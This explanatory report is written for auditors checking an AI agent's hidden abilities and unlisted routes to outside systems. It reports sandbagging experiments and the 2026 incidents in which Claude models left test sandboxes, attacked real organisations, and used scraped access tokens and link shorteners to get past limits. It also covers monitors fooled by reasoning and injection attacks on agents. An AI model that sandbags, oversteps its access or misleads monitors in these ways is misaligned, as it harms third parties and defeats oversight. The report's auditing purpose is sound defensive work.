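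The probes did better than the auditors realised. They gave consistently high readings for Cedar in the first round, but the auditors didn't trust them, partly because double negatives also produced high readings. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models, which might disrupt whatever was holding back their performance. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by an average of 9% on tests where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. That difference is too small and too variable to identify which models are sandbagging.

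Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on one example from the relevant test restored the performance of both sandbagging models, but it also produced a similar rise in an honest model's score, which made detection unreliable. The restored score may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model could do. But an auditor who learns that a model deliberately held back has reason to distrust its other results.

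The game involved only ten models, including the practice round, and one team of auditors, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In the final game, both sandbaggers were based on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their makers had trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that did reason about it might reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, or might resist the auditors' methods.

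### What each result supports

An auditor can usually run the tests in the order below, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The first three give the model more and more help. Probing requires access to the model's files, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a copy of the deployment | The ability is unused | The ability is latent, withheld or absent |
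| Improve the prompt and tools | The ability is latent or withheld, provided that the prompt didn't supply it | All three explanations remain; a score far below guessing points to withholding |
| Fine-tune on a few examples | The ability was probably latent or withheld, unless the examples taught it | Absence becomes more likely, depending on how well the training works on known hidden abilities |
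| Probe the activations | The model holds relevant information, or may be holding back; this doesn't show that it can do the task | Little changes, since probes also failed on Oak |

No test in the table reliably separates a latent ability from a withheld one. A sudden large improvement after one example suggests withholding, but models that aren't withholding anything sometimes improve the same way. For the fake invoice, the company may not need to know which it is, because in both cases the model has the ability and the deployment fails to bring it out.

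### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the task from the examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work on fine-tuning models after safety training, it was often unclear whether the fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or restored one that had been removed.

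In the sandbagging game, training clearly taught most models to win one of the tests, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded in the same way. After training on one winning game, they won nearly every time because they only had to repeat its moves. Oak's improvement on the security puzzles is harder to interpret. The password raised its score by 13 percentage points, while training raised it by about 35. The other 22 or so points can't have come from the performance that the password unlocked. The training example may have taught Oak something new, or it may have drawn out an ability that stayed latent even with the password.

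The main reply is that a few examples contain too little information to teach a complex skill. An answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so 512 answers carry at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. That is too little to hold the biology and law a model needs for hundreds of new questions, but the answers can prompt the model to use what it already knows. Similarly, one solved programming problem can show a model what a good solution looks like but can't teach the model to program. The argument fails for tic-tac-toe because the example contained everything needed to pass the test.

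Harding and Sharadin also argue that if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, the ability was probably there already. They suggest that evaluators could use the amount of computation to measure how hard an ability is to draw out, but they don't propose a threshold. Teaching a new ability can take little computation too, as tic-tac-toe shows, so the auditor also needs to check what the fine-tuning examples contain.

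Another check is whether the improvement extends to problems unlike the examples. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one group of mathematics problems unlocked performance on the others, and training on programming could unlock performance on mathematics. Such broad improvement would be hard to explain as learning from the examples. But a lack of broad improvement doesn't show that the ability is absent. Oak was holding back only on tasks like the security puzzles, so training on other tests didn't improve its score on the puzzles.

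The auditor can also give the same examples to a similar model known to lack the ability. If both improve by ten points, the examples probably taught them something or clarified the format. If only the model under test improves, it probably had the ability already. For the fake invoice, the auditor would train both models on a few examples from one supplier and test them on invoices from suppliers with different layouts.

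The distinction matters less when an attacker could train the model. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune it, and an ability that takes one example to teach is about as dangerous as one the model already had. If the company rents a model that no outsider can train, an attacker has only prompts and tools. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model's abilities by what a reasonable prompt can bring out, which suits the rented model. For that company, success after fine-tuning overstates what an attacker could get from the agent today.

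### When every attempt fails

A model may have an ability even if every test fails to reveal it. Greenblatt and colleagues say it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has found. Taylor and colleagues describe two ways a sandbagging model might also resist training. It could perform well on the training examples and continue to hold back elsewhere, or it could underperform so consistently that reinforcement learning never has a good answer to reinforce. They didn't test whether models can do either on purpose.

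Evaluators reply that failed attempts can still make an ability unlikely, and that they can estimate how unlikely by trying their methods on models with known hidden abilities. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could write a convincing fake invoice, and has a method that finds such abilities 90% of the time when they exist. If the method fails, the chance that the ability exists falls to about 4%:

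(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) = 0.041

If the method finds half of such abilities, the chance falls only to about 18%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the share the method finds, which evaluators have to measure on artificial cases such as password-locked models.

Those cases may be too easy, since both Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons could be harder to draw out. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though all of them unlocked with a fairly small number of examples. A careful auditor would therefore assume a lower success rate than the one measured on locked models.

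The auditor should also report how much effort went into trying to elicit the ability. For example, the report could state that the model produced no acceptable fake invoice in 200 tries, with a given set of prompts and tools, after training on 50 examples. No test can show that the model is unable to forge invoices under any conditions. The company can compare the auditor's effort with what an attacker could plausibly put in, and repeat the tests when it changes the model or when researchers publish a better method of elicitation.

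## Open routes that nobody had listed

Failing to find a route doesn't show that none exists, so an auditor who lists what a system can reach has the same problem as one who tests for hidden abilities. The four approaches disagree first on whether anyone can ever complete such a list. The best evidence comes from a group of tests in 2026 in which Anthropic wrongly believed that its Claude models had no internet access.

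These were cybersecurity tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Each was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access. In some of the tests it did, and in seven runs a model used that access to attack real organisations' systems.

The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, and their task was to attack something, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a bookkeeping agent would do. The open connection is more instructive, because any deployment could have the same configuration error.

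### How Anthropic found the incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs. In four of those runs, Claude attacked the same organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access.

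For its review, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its *transcripts*, the records of what a model wrote, did and got back. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a set from runs that also had internet access but that the search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest of the other three dated from April.

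Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

None of these totals measures how often models misuse an open route. The 141,006 runs could have had access but are not confirmed exposures, and the 481 million were selected using deliberately broad criteria.

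### Why the route escaped notice

The tests came from an outside company, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left both unaware that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could contact in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

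The models also got onto the internet in different ways:

| Model | Runs | Route to the internet | Why it looked beyond the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Its own machine had direct access | It couldn't find the secret text on the intended target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials it found during the task | Its plan required a public software registry |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target machines had access | Its target shut down after 24 hours |
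| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Apparently the same as the research model | It had accidentally cut off its own target |

An engineer who tried to open a website from the model's own machine would have found the first route immediately, but probably not the other two. Finding those would have required repeating the attempt from every machine the model could connect to and with every credential it could find. The invoice agent's payment key is the same kind of route as the one Mythos 5 used. It becomes a route only when someone reads the file and tries the key.

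A short trial run wouldn't have been enough either. Mythos 5 was on the internet by its 30th action, but the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company.

### What a search of the logs can miss

It is hard to search logs after the fact for misuse of an open route when nobody knows which runs had access to it. Anthropic first had to pick out the runs with internet access, and it overlooked some transcripts as a result. The wider scan reduced this problem by looking for signs of access in every transcript it covered.

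Even a perfect search of the transcripts would find only the routes that a model had used. If a machine has an open connection and the model never tries it, the transcript looks the same as one from a sealed machine. The wider scan is therefore good evidence that those transcripts contain no worse incident, but weak evidence that no other routes were open. Anthropic says a separate check of recent internal tests found several configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the test environment.

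The reviewer can also misjudge what the transcript contains. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact AI monitors on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

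With the research model, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions alone and caught that incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. The monitor also caught the Opus 4.7 incident with the reasoning included. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents.

Independent reviewers may find more. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from that investigation yet. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic's first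 search missed an incident.

Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomes this but argues that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but Krell's point about volume is hard to dispute when a single search covers 481 million transcripts.

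### Two accounts of what the models believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. The models believed this because they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and because such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions. But it acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real.

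In September, Anthropic revised this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The main evidence for the new account concerns Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on a public software registry. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access.

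A second experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that its target might be real, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It gave up uploading the package by that route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

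The older account fits Opus 4.7 somewhat better. That model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. The research model is harder to classify. It stopped on its own once it identified a company as real, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

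An auditor who only wants to know what the models could reach doesn't need to know which of the two accounts is right, since the route was open either way, but someone trying to prevent a repeat does. If a model is honestly mistaken about its surroundings, a more accurate prompt should solve most of the problem, but a model that explains away evidence may explain away parts of the prompt too.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, it also simulated software and data work that the model couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 15%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

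### Credentials on other people's websites

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less serious, of Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The case most relevant to auditors involved *access tokens*, strings of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission. Mythos 5 was trying to use a local government's property map to work out where a photograph had been taken. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model had only a limited ability to click through web pages, so it took tokens from the site's settings file and requested the map data directly from the server. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the tokens worked, that the data normally cost money, and that the website sends the settings file to visitors' browsers.

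The invoice agent's payment key is also a working credential in a settings file, but the company owns that file and could search it. Anthropic could not have searched every public website for tokens that a model might find. If an agent can open any web page, its reach depends on how strangers have set up their servers, and changes when they change that setup. An auditor can record that the agent has open web access, but can't list everything the agent could reach through it.

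In the second token case, a state agency's public data dashboard gave a token to any visitor, and Mythos 5 used one to query the agency's database without paying. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms* appears to describe this case. In its account, Claude found the method through an archived copy of a government website. The data were total vote counts. Anthropic said in The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) that Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any records.

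Accounts of the Georgia case differ on the setting. International Business Times UK reports that it happened during a researcher's internal statistics project, while an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* said it happened during a training run. An auditor would need to know which is right, because a company may monitor its training runs and its employees' use of a model differently.

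Anthropic had restricted the length of the web addresses that some of its page-fetching tools would accept, partly to block attacks that hide commands in an address. Search Engine Journal reports that several models used free link-shortening services to get past the limit. A tool inventory listing the limit would have described the configuration correctly but understated what the models could reach.

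On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later and almost three weeks after publishing the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. The discovery doesn't contradict those results, because Anthropic had said only that the scan found nothing else as severe as the break-ins. But a company that searches its logs for break-ins can't assume that the search would also find a false police report.

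The police department called the delay unacceptable. On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Remedies that can find a route

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, which Anthropic published in August. By default, a cybersecurity test should run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester should verify this before every test begins. A check that covered the three routes in the incidents would have three parts:

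1. Try to contact an outside address from the model's own machine.
2. Try again from each machine that the model could take over or send traffic through.
3. Search everything the model can read for credentials, and find out what each one opens.

The first part takes minutes and can run automatically, while the other two take longer. But even a thorough check covers only the moment when someone runs it, and these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The research model looked for other routes only after its target had shut down partway through.

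The practices also include having the model under test read its sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely, cut off internet access, and ideally run it inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape harms nobody. This practice is the most likely to find a route that no engineer has thought of, including a software flaw like the one OpenAI's models exploited.

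If the model finds no way out, the result is only as strong as the effort put into the search, as with any failed attempt to draw out an ability. A sandbagging model might also find a way out and not report it. The method can't reveal open routes in environments where nobody applies it. Anthropic had already been using its models to probe its own sandboxes, but it concedes that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

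Live monitoring finds a route when a model tries to use it. Anthropic built a program to detect when a model probes its sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

An older monitor, which Anthropic built to stop dangerous actions by its coding agents, did less well on the same transcripts. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. In Anthropic's tests, its newer blocking tools stopped all of the website cases from October, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is unsurprising, since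 Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it gives little indication of how the tools would handle a new kind of route.

### Remedies that limit the damage

Anthropic also says testers should phrase limits as instructions. If the connection turns out to be open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as fakes, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. An instruction doesn't reveal or close any route, so it only helps if the model follows it.

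In the replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to leave all other systems alone. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. A single instruction at the start of a run of thousands of actions may therefore have little effect by the end, although the experiment tested reminders in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong.

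Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one fails. Giving agents a working way to quit helps for the same reason. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the quit command didn't work. When researchers replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to end the task, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

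Blocking all outbound traffic by default, as Anthropic now does on its computing clusters, also limits the damage from routes that nobody has found. The company lists the connections it permits and blocks the rest, so it no longer has to list every possible way out, which it can't do. Auditors can then investigate the blocked attempts.

A block can fail because the software that enforces it has a flaw, or because a permitted machine passes traffic on, as the research model's targets did. A permitted connection can also lead to harm without any block failing. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

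In October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. That is practical for a test, but not for an agent whose job requires the web. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* advises companies to assume that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown otherwise. Sophos sells security products, so it may benefit from this advice, and testing can't fully prove containment. Still, it is right that companies should need evidence of containment before relying on it.

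If the company with the invoice agent followed this advice, it would limit the document fetcher to the three suppliers' sites the fetcher has contacted, and add others as new suppliers appeared. The payment key would still be in the settings file, but the agent could no longer use the fetcher to send it to the bank unless one of the permitted sites forwarded the request.

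## Does past disuse predict future disuse?

Limiting the document fetcher to the three sites it has already contacted, or removing a tool after 90 idle days, relies on the agent's future work resembling its past work. If it does, simple statistics can show how strongly past disuse predicts future disuse. However, several recent experiments show how easily future work can differ from past work.

### What zero uses can prove

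Suppose the invoice agent has the same small chance, p, of calling a particular tool in every session, and that no session affects another. The chance of n sessions without a call is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would produce such an idle record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

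Painsky (2022) derives the *rule of three* this way in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. For 3,000 idle sessions, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% per session. The agent runs about 12,000 sessions a year, so a quarter without any use is still consistent with an average of up to 12 uses a year, though the true figure may be zero. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no trial patient has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

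The yearly limit depends on the length of the window, not on how busy the agent is. The window covers about a quarter of a year, so the limit for the next year is 3 × 4 = 12 uses, whether the agent ran 300 sessions in that quarter or 300,000. To bring the limit down to one use a year, the company would need three years without a use. Even if the 400 days of records that AWS keeps showed no use, the limit would still be almost three uses a year.

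A quarter without use can mislead a reviewer about the payment-recall tool. If payments go astray four times a year on average, there is about a 37% chance that none will in a given quarter.

A reviewer who searches 40 tools for idle ones needs a higher bound on each tool's rate of use, because some tools may have gone unused by chance. The usual correction divides the 0.05 error probability by 40, which raises the bound to 0.22% per session, or 27 uses a year. This correction requires knowing the number of possibilities, and nobody knows that number for web addresses. Painsky derives a bound that holds for any number of possibilities. If the fetcher had made 1,000 requests, the bound for the most likely address it had never contacted would be about 0.8% per request, compared with 0.3% for one address chosen in advance.

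### The chance of a first use

The rule of three ignores the tools that the agent does use, although they also carry information about the idle ones. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which came out of wartime work on the Enigma cipher, uses the rarest of them:

Chance that the next call goes to a tool never yet called ≈ tools called exactly once ÷ all calls

If the agent made 9,000 calls in its 3,000 sessions and called three of its tools exactly once, the estimate is 3/9,000, or one call in 3,000. This works because a call picked at random from the record has a 3 in 9,000 chance of being the only call to its tool, and such a call would still have been a first use if it had come last.

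At three calls per session, the Good–Turing estimate is 0.1% per session for all 26 idle tools together, whereas the rule of three allows up to 0.1% for each. But the Good–Turing figure is an estimate, not an upper limit, and it is based on only three tools that the agent called exactly once. If the agent had happened to call six tools exactly once, the estimate would have doubled.

Software testers face a similar question when they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called *fuzzing*, and find no faults. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. It had no statistical rule for when to stop testing and relied mostly on the researcher's experience. Böhme proposes borrowing methods from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen once or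 twice:

Number still unseen ≈ (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

If the invoice agent called three tools once and two tools twice, it would eventually use about two of its idle tools (9 ÷ 4 = 2.25). Nearly all of those first uses would come within the next 27,000 calls, or nine months, according to Böhme's extrapolation formula. The formula doesn't show which tools the agent would use, so a reviewer still wouldn't know which to keep.

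The Good–Turing estimate is too high when rare events occur together. If the agent called all three of its rare tools while handling one disputed invoice, only one session in 3,000 brought anything new, but counting tools gives three. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects for this by counting the sessions that contain a tool seen in no other session. On test runs of eight programs, the median error with this correction was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

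### Forecasting from near misses

A log shows whether the agent called a tool, but not how likely the call was. One invoice might give the agent a one-in-50 chance of calling the bank-details editor and another a one-in-a-million chance, yet in both cases the log would usually show no call. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance of a behavior for each input and uses the highest values to predict what will happen across many more inputs.

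They found that when the highest chance in a set of inputs is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the company tests 1,000 recorded invoices. The tenth-riskiest leads the agent to call the editor once in 10,000 attempts (10^−4) and the riskiest once in 1,000 (10^−3), so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter gives 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest of 10,000 invoices, and the next step gives about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values, because chance could too easily distort a line through only two.

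Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

A small chance of use in each session can also make use likely over a year. If each of 12,000 sessions has a one-in-10,000 chance of a call to the editor, the chance of at least one call in the year is about 70%.

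Measuring such small chances by repeatedly running the model on the same invoice takes thousands of runs, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them from the model's output probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not be able to see. Their forecasts also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. They didn't study what happens when the kind of request changes or when attackers adjust their requests to the model.

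### When conditions change

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who finds no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An auditor who finds that an AI system has not used a tool has to ask similar questions, and also whether the conditions that kept the system from using it will last.

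Applying the rule of three to 3,000 sessions assumes that the sessions are independent. For a task that depends on the time of year, they amount to one observation, because they all fall in the same quarter. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form of the rule, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. When n is 1, the upper bound on the probability of use is 95%. A quarter in which the agent filed no tax return is therefore almost no evidence about whether it will file one in the next quarter.

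A new model may use the same tools very differently. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments where they could consult records of earlier work. GPT-5.4 consulted them 0.14 times per task, and GPT-5.5 consulted them 6.41 times. A company that upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 might see a rarely used tool immediately become one of its most used.

Retraining can change habits too. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent that its developers trained in five rounds. The share of its tool-using steps that included several calls at once fell from 41% after the second round to 0.2% after the third.

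The company may not know that its model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment in May and June 2026 on what was nominally the same version of GPT-4o. An effect appeared in all eight May runs and in none of the eight June runs. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, which is plausible but inferred from a single case.

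**The wording of requests.** *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models choose the narrowest option that will do the job. The tasks involved email, online shopping and files. The tools had five levels of power, but the models weren't told about the levels. In one part, the models chose a skill from a list of 20 for each of 600 requests. In the other, they received a skill's full instructions and chose tools for 1,543 requests. They named the tools but didn't have to run them.

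Between 36% and 53% of skill choices and 45% to 67% of tool choices failed, depending on the model. Wording made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5% of tool requests when the narrow option was obvious, but on 97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer details from the user, so a log of only clearly worded requests would have made the model look very restrained.

The failure rates overstate how often the models chose excessive power. In the tool test, a model failed if it chose any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one, or if its answer was missing or unreadable. In that test overall, GPT-5.4 chose excessive tools less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (44% against 59%) and failed more often only because it gave no usable answer to 23% of the requests. The paper concludes that GPT-5.4 is less safe than GPT-5.4-mini because it failed more often in every setting.

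**Attackers.** In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes, inserting malicious instructions while the agents worked on ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that decided each step as they went, and 79% of the time against agents that first wrote a plan.

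The researchers wrote the malicious instructions to look plausible and added no defences, so a protected agent would probably do better. They didn't report how many attacks used tools the agent would not otherwise have used. But the ordinary tasks needed fewer than six tools on average, so most of the 122 tools were unused in any given task and available to an attacker.

Attackers also learn from what fails. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of a program. The chance of finding a given fault rises as such a fuzzer runs, so the standard estimates of residual risk are much too low. If an attacker were refining malicious invoices against an agent, estimates based on the agent's past disuse of a capability would be too low for the same reason.

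### What agents try when their usual tools fail

Failures may be the most important of these changes because they happen in ordinary work, without an attacker or an upgrade. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool prematurely 53 times, and 48 of those choices came after a narrow tool had failed, so a log from a period without failures would have contained only the other 5.

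General safety training doesn't reliably stop models from choosing broad tools too early. The researchers tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other developers had trained to refuse harmful tasks. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its rate of choosing broad tools too early rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better, lowering the rate to 19% in the best of three small models.

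*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* on eight models in October. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three narrow tools do this through the normal personnel system. The three broad tools include one that writes directly to the employee database and another that uses master credentials to change every company directory. The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a maintenance notice, but a second call to the same tool would succeed.

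The researchers compared five conditions: no extra information, an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry before moving to a stronger one, a label on each tool showing its power, both the instruction and the labels, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used a broad tool.

| Model | First call, no extra information | Any of five turns, no extra information | Any of five turns, instruction and power labels |
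|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The extra chances that five turns give an agent to use a broad tool don't explain the difference. When the researchers let every tool work on the first call, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. They ran this comparison only on the three smallest models. Tool failures didn't affect the third, Llama, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

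The figures in the second column are also much higher than the original benchmark's, which don't count calls to a broad tool once the agent has tried all three narrow ones. On that measure, Kimi K2.5 misused broad tools in 18% of scenarios instead of 87%. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent will start using an idle tool needs the larger figure.

Power labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. With the labels, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B turned to a broad tool too early fell from 38% to 19%, but the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77% to 73%. In a scenario about publishing an article, the model without labels tried one narrow tool, got an error, and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools before switching. With the instruction as well, it retried the first tool, and this time it worked.

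The irrelevant label, response times, also had an effect, raising DeepSeek's rate of choosing a broad tool too early from 19% to 31%. A routine edit to a server's tool descriptions might therefore bring an idle tool into use, even if the tools stayed the same.

The researchers simulated the tools and ran each condition once, with the tools in one order. Real failures are also less regular than those in the test, where every narrow tool returned a single error. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular deployment, but for most of the models the effect of tool failure is too large to be due to chance in one run.

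Agents also respond differently to failure. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gave agents three groups of scheduling tools and changed which group worked. One agent kept calling the tools it knew and never tried the unused group. Another tried all three groups within a turn, found the one that worked, and used only that group afterwards. Several of the Claude models that attacked real organisations during security tests had also looked for other routes after the intended one failed.

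### Windows and stress tests

A useful observation window has to cover the company's whole calendar, so for the invoice agent it should last at least a year. It should also restart whenever the model, its instructions or its tool descriptions change. If the company changes models every few months, no window will last a year.

Replaying old tasks resolves much of the conflict. If the company keeps a year of invoices, tax filings and misdirected payments, it can run them through the new model in a test environment within days and see how that model handles a full year's range of tasks.

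The reviewer should also record how often the agent's usual tools failed during the window. If the supplier lookup never failed, the reviewer can't tell from the record what the agent would do if it did. If it failed in 60 sessions and the agent never used a particular idle tool in any of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance that the agent uses that tool when the lookup fails.

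A company doesn't have to wait for failures, because it can cause them:

1. Replay a varied sample of past tasks with all 40 tools available, using harmless imitations of any tool that moves money or changes records.
2. Make one of the regularly used tools fail. Try a brief error, an outage that lasts the whole session, and a plausible but wrong answer.
3. Record every idle tool that the agent tries.
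4. Repeat this for each regularly used tool, and again after each change of model or instructions.

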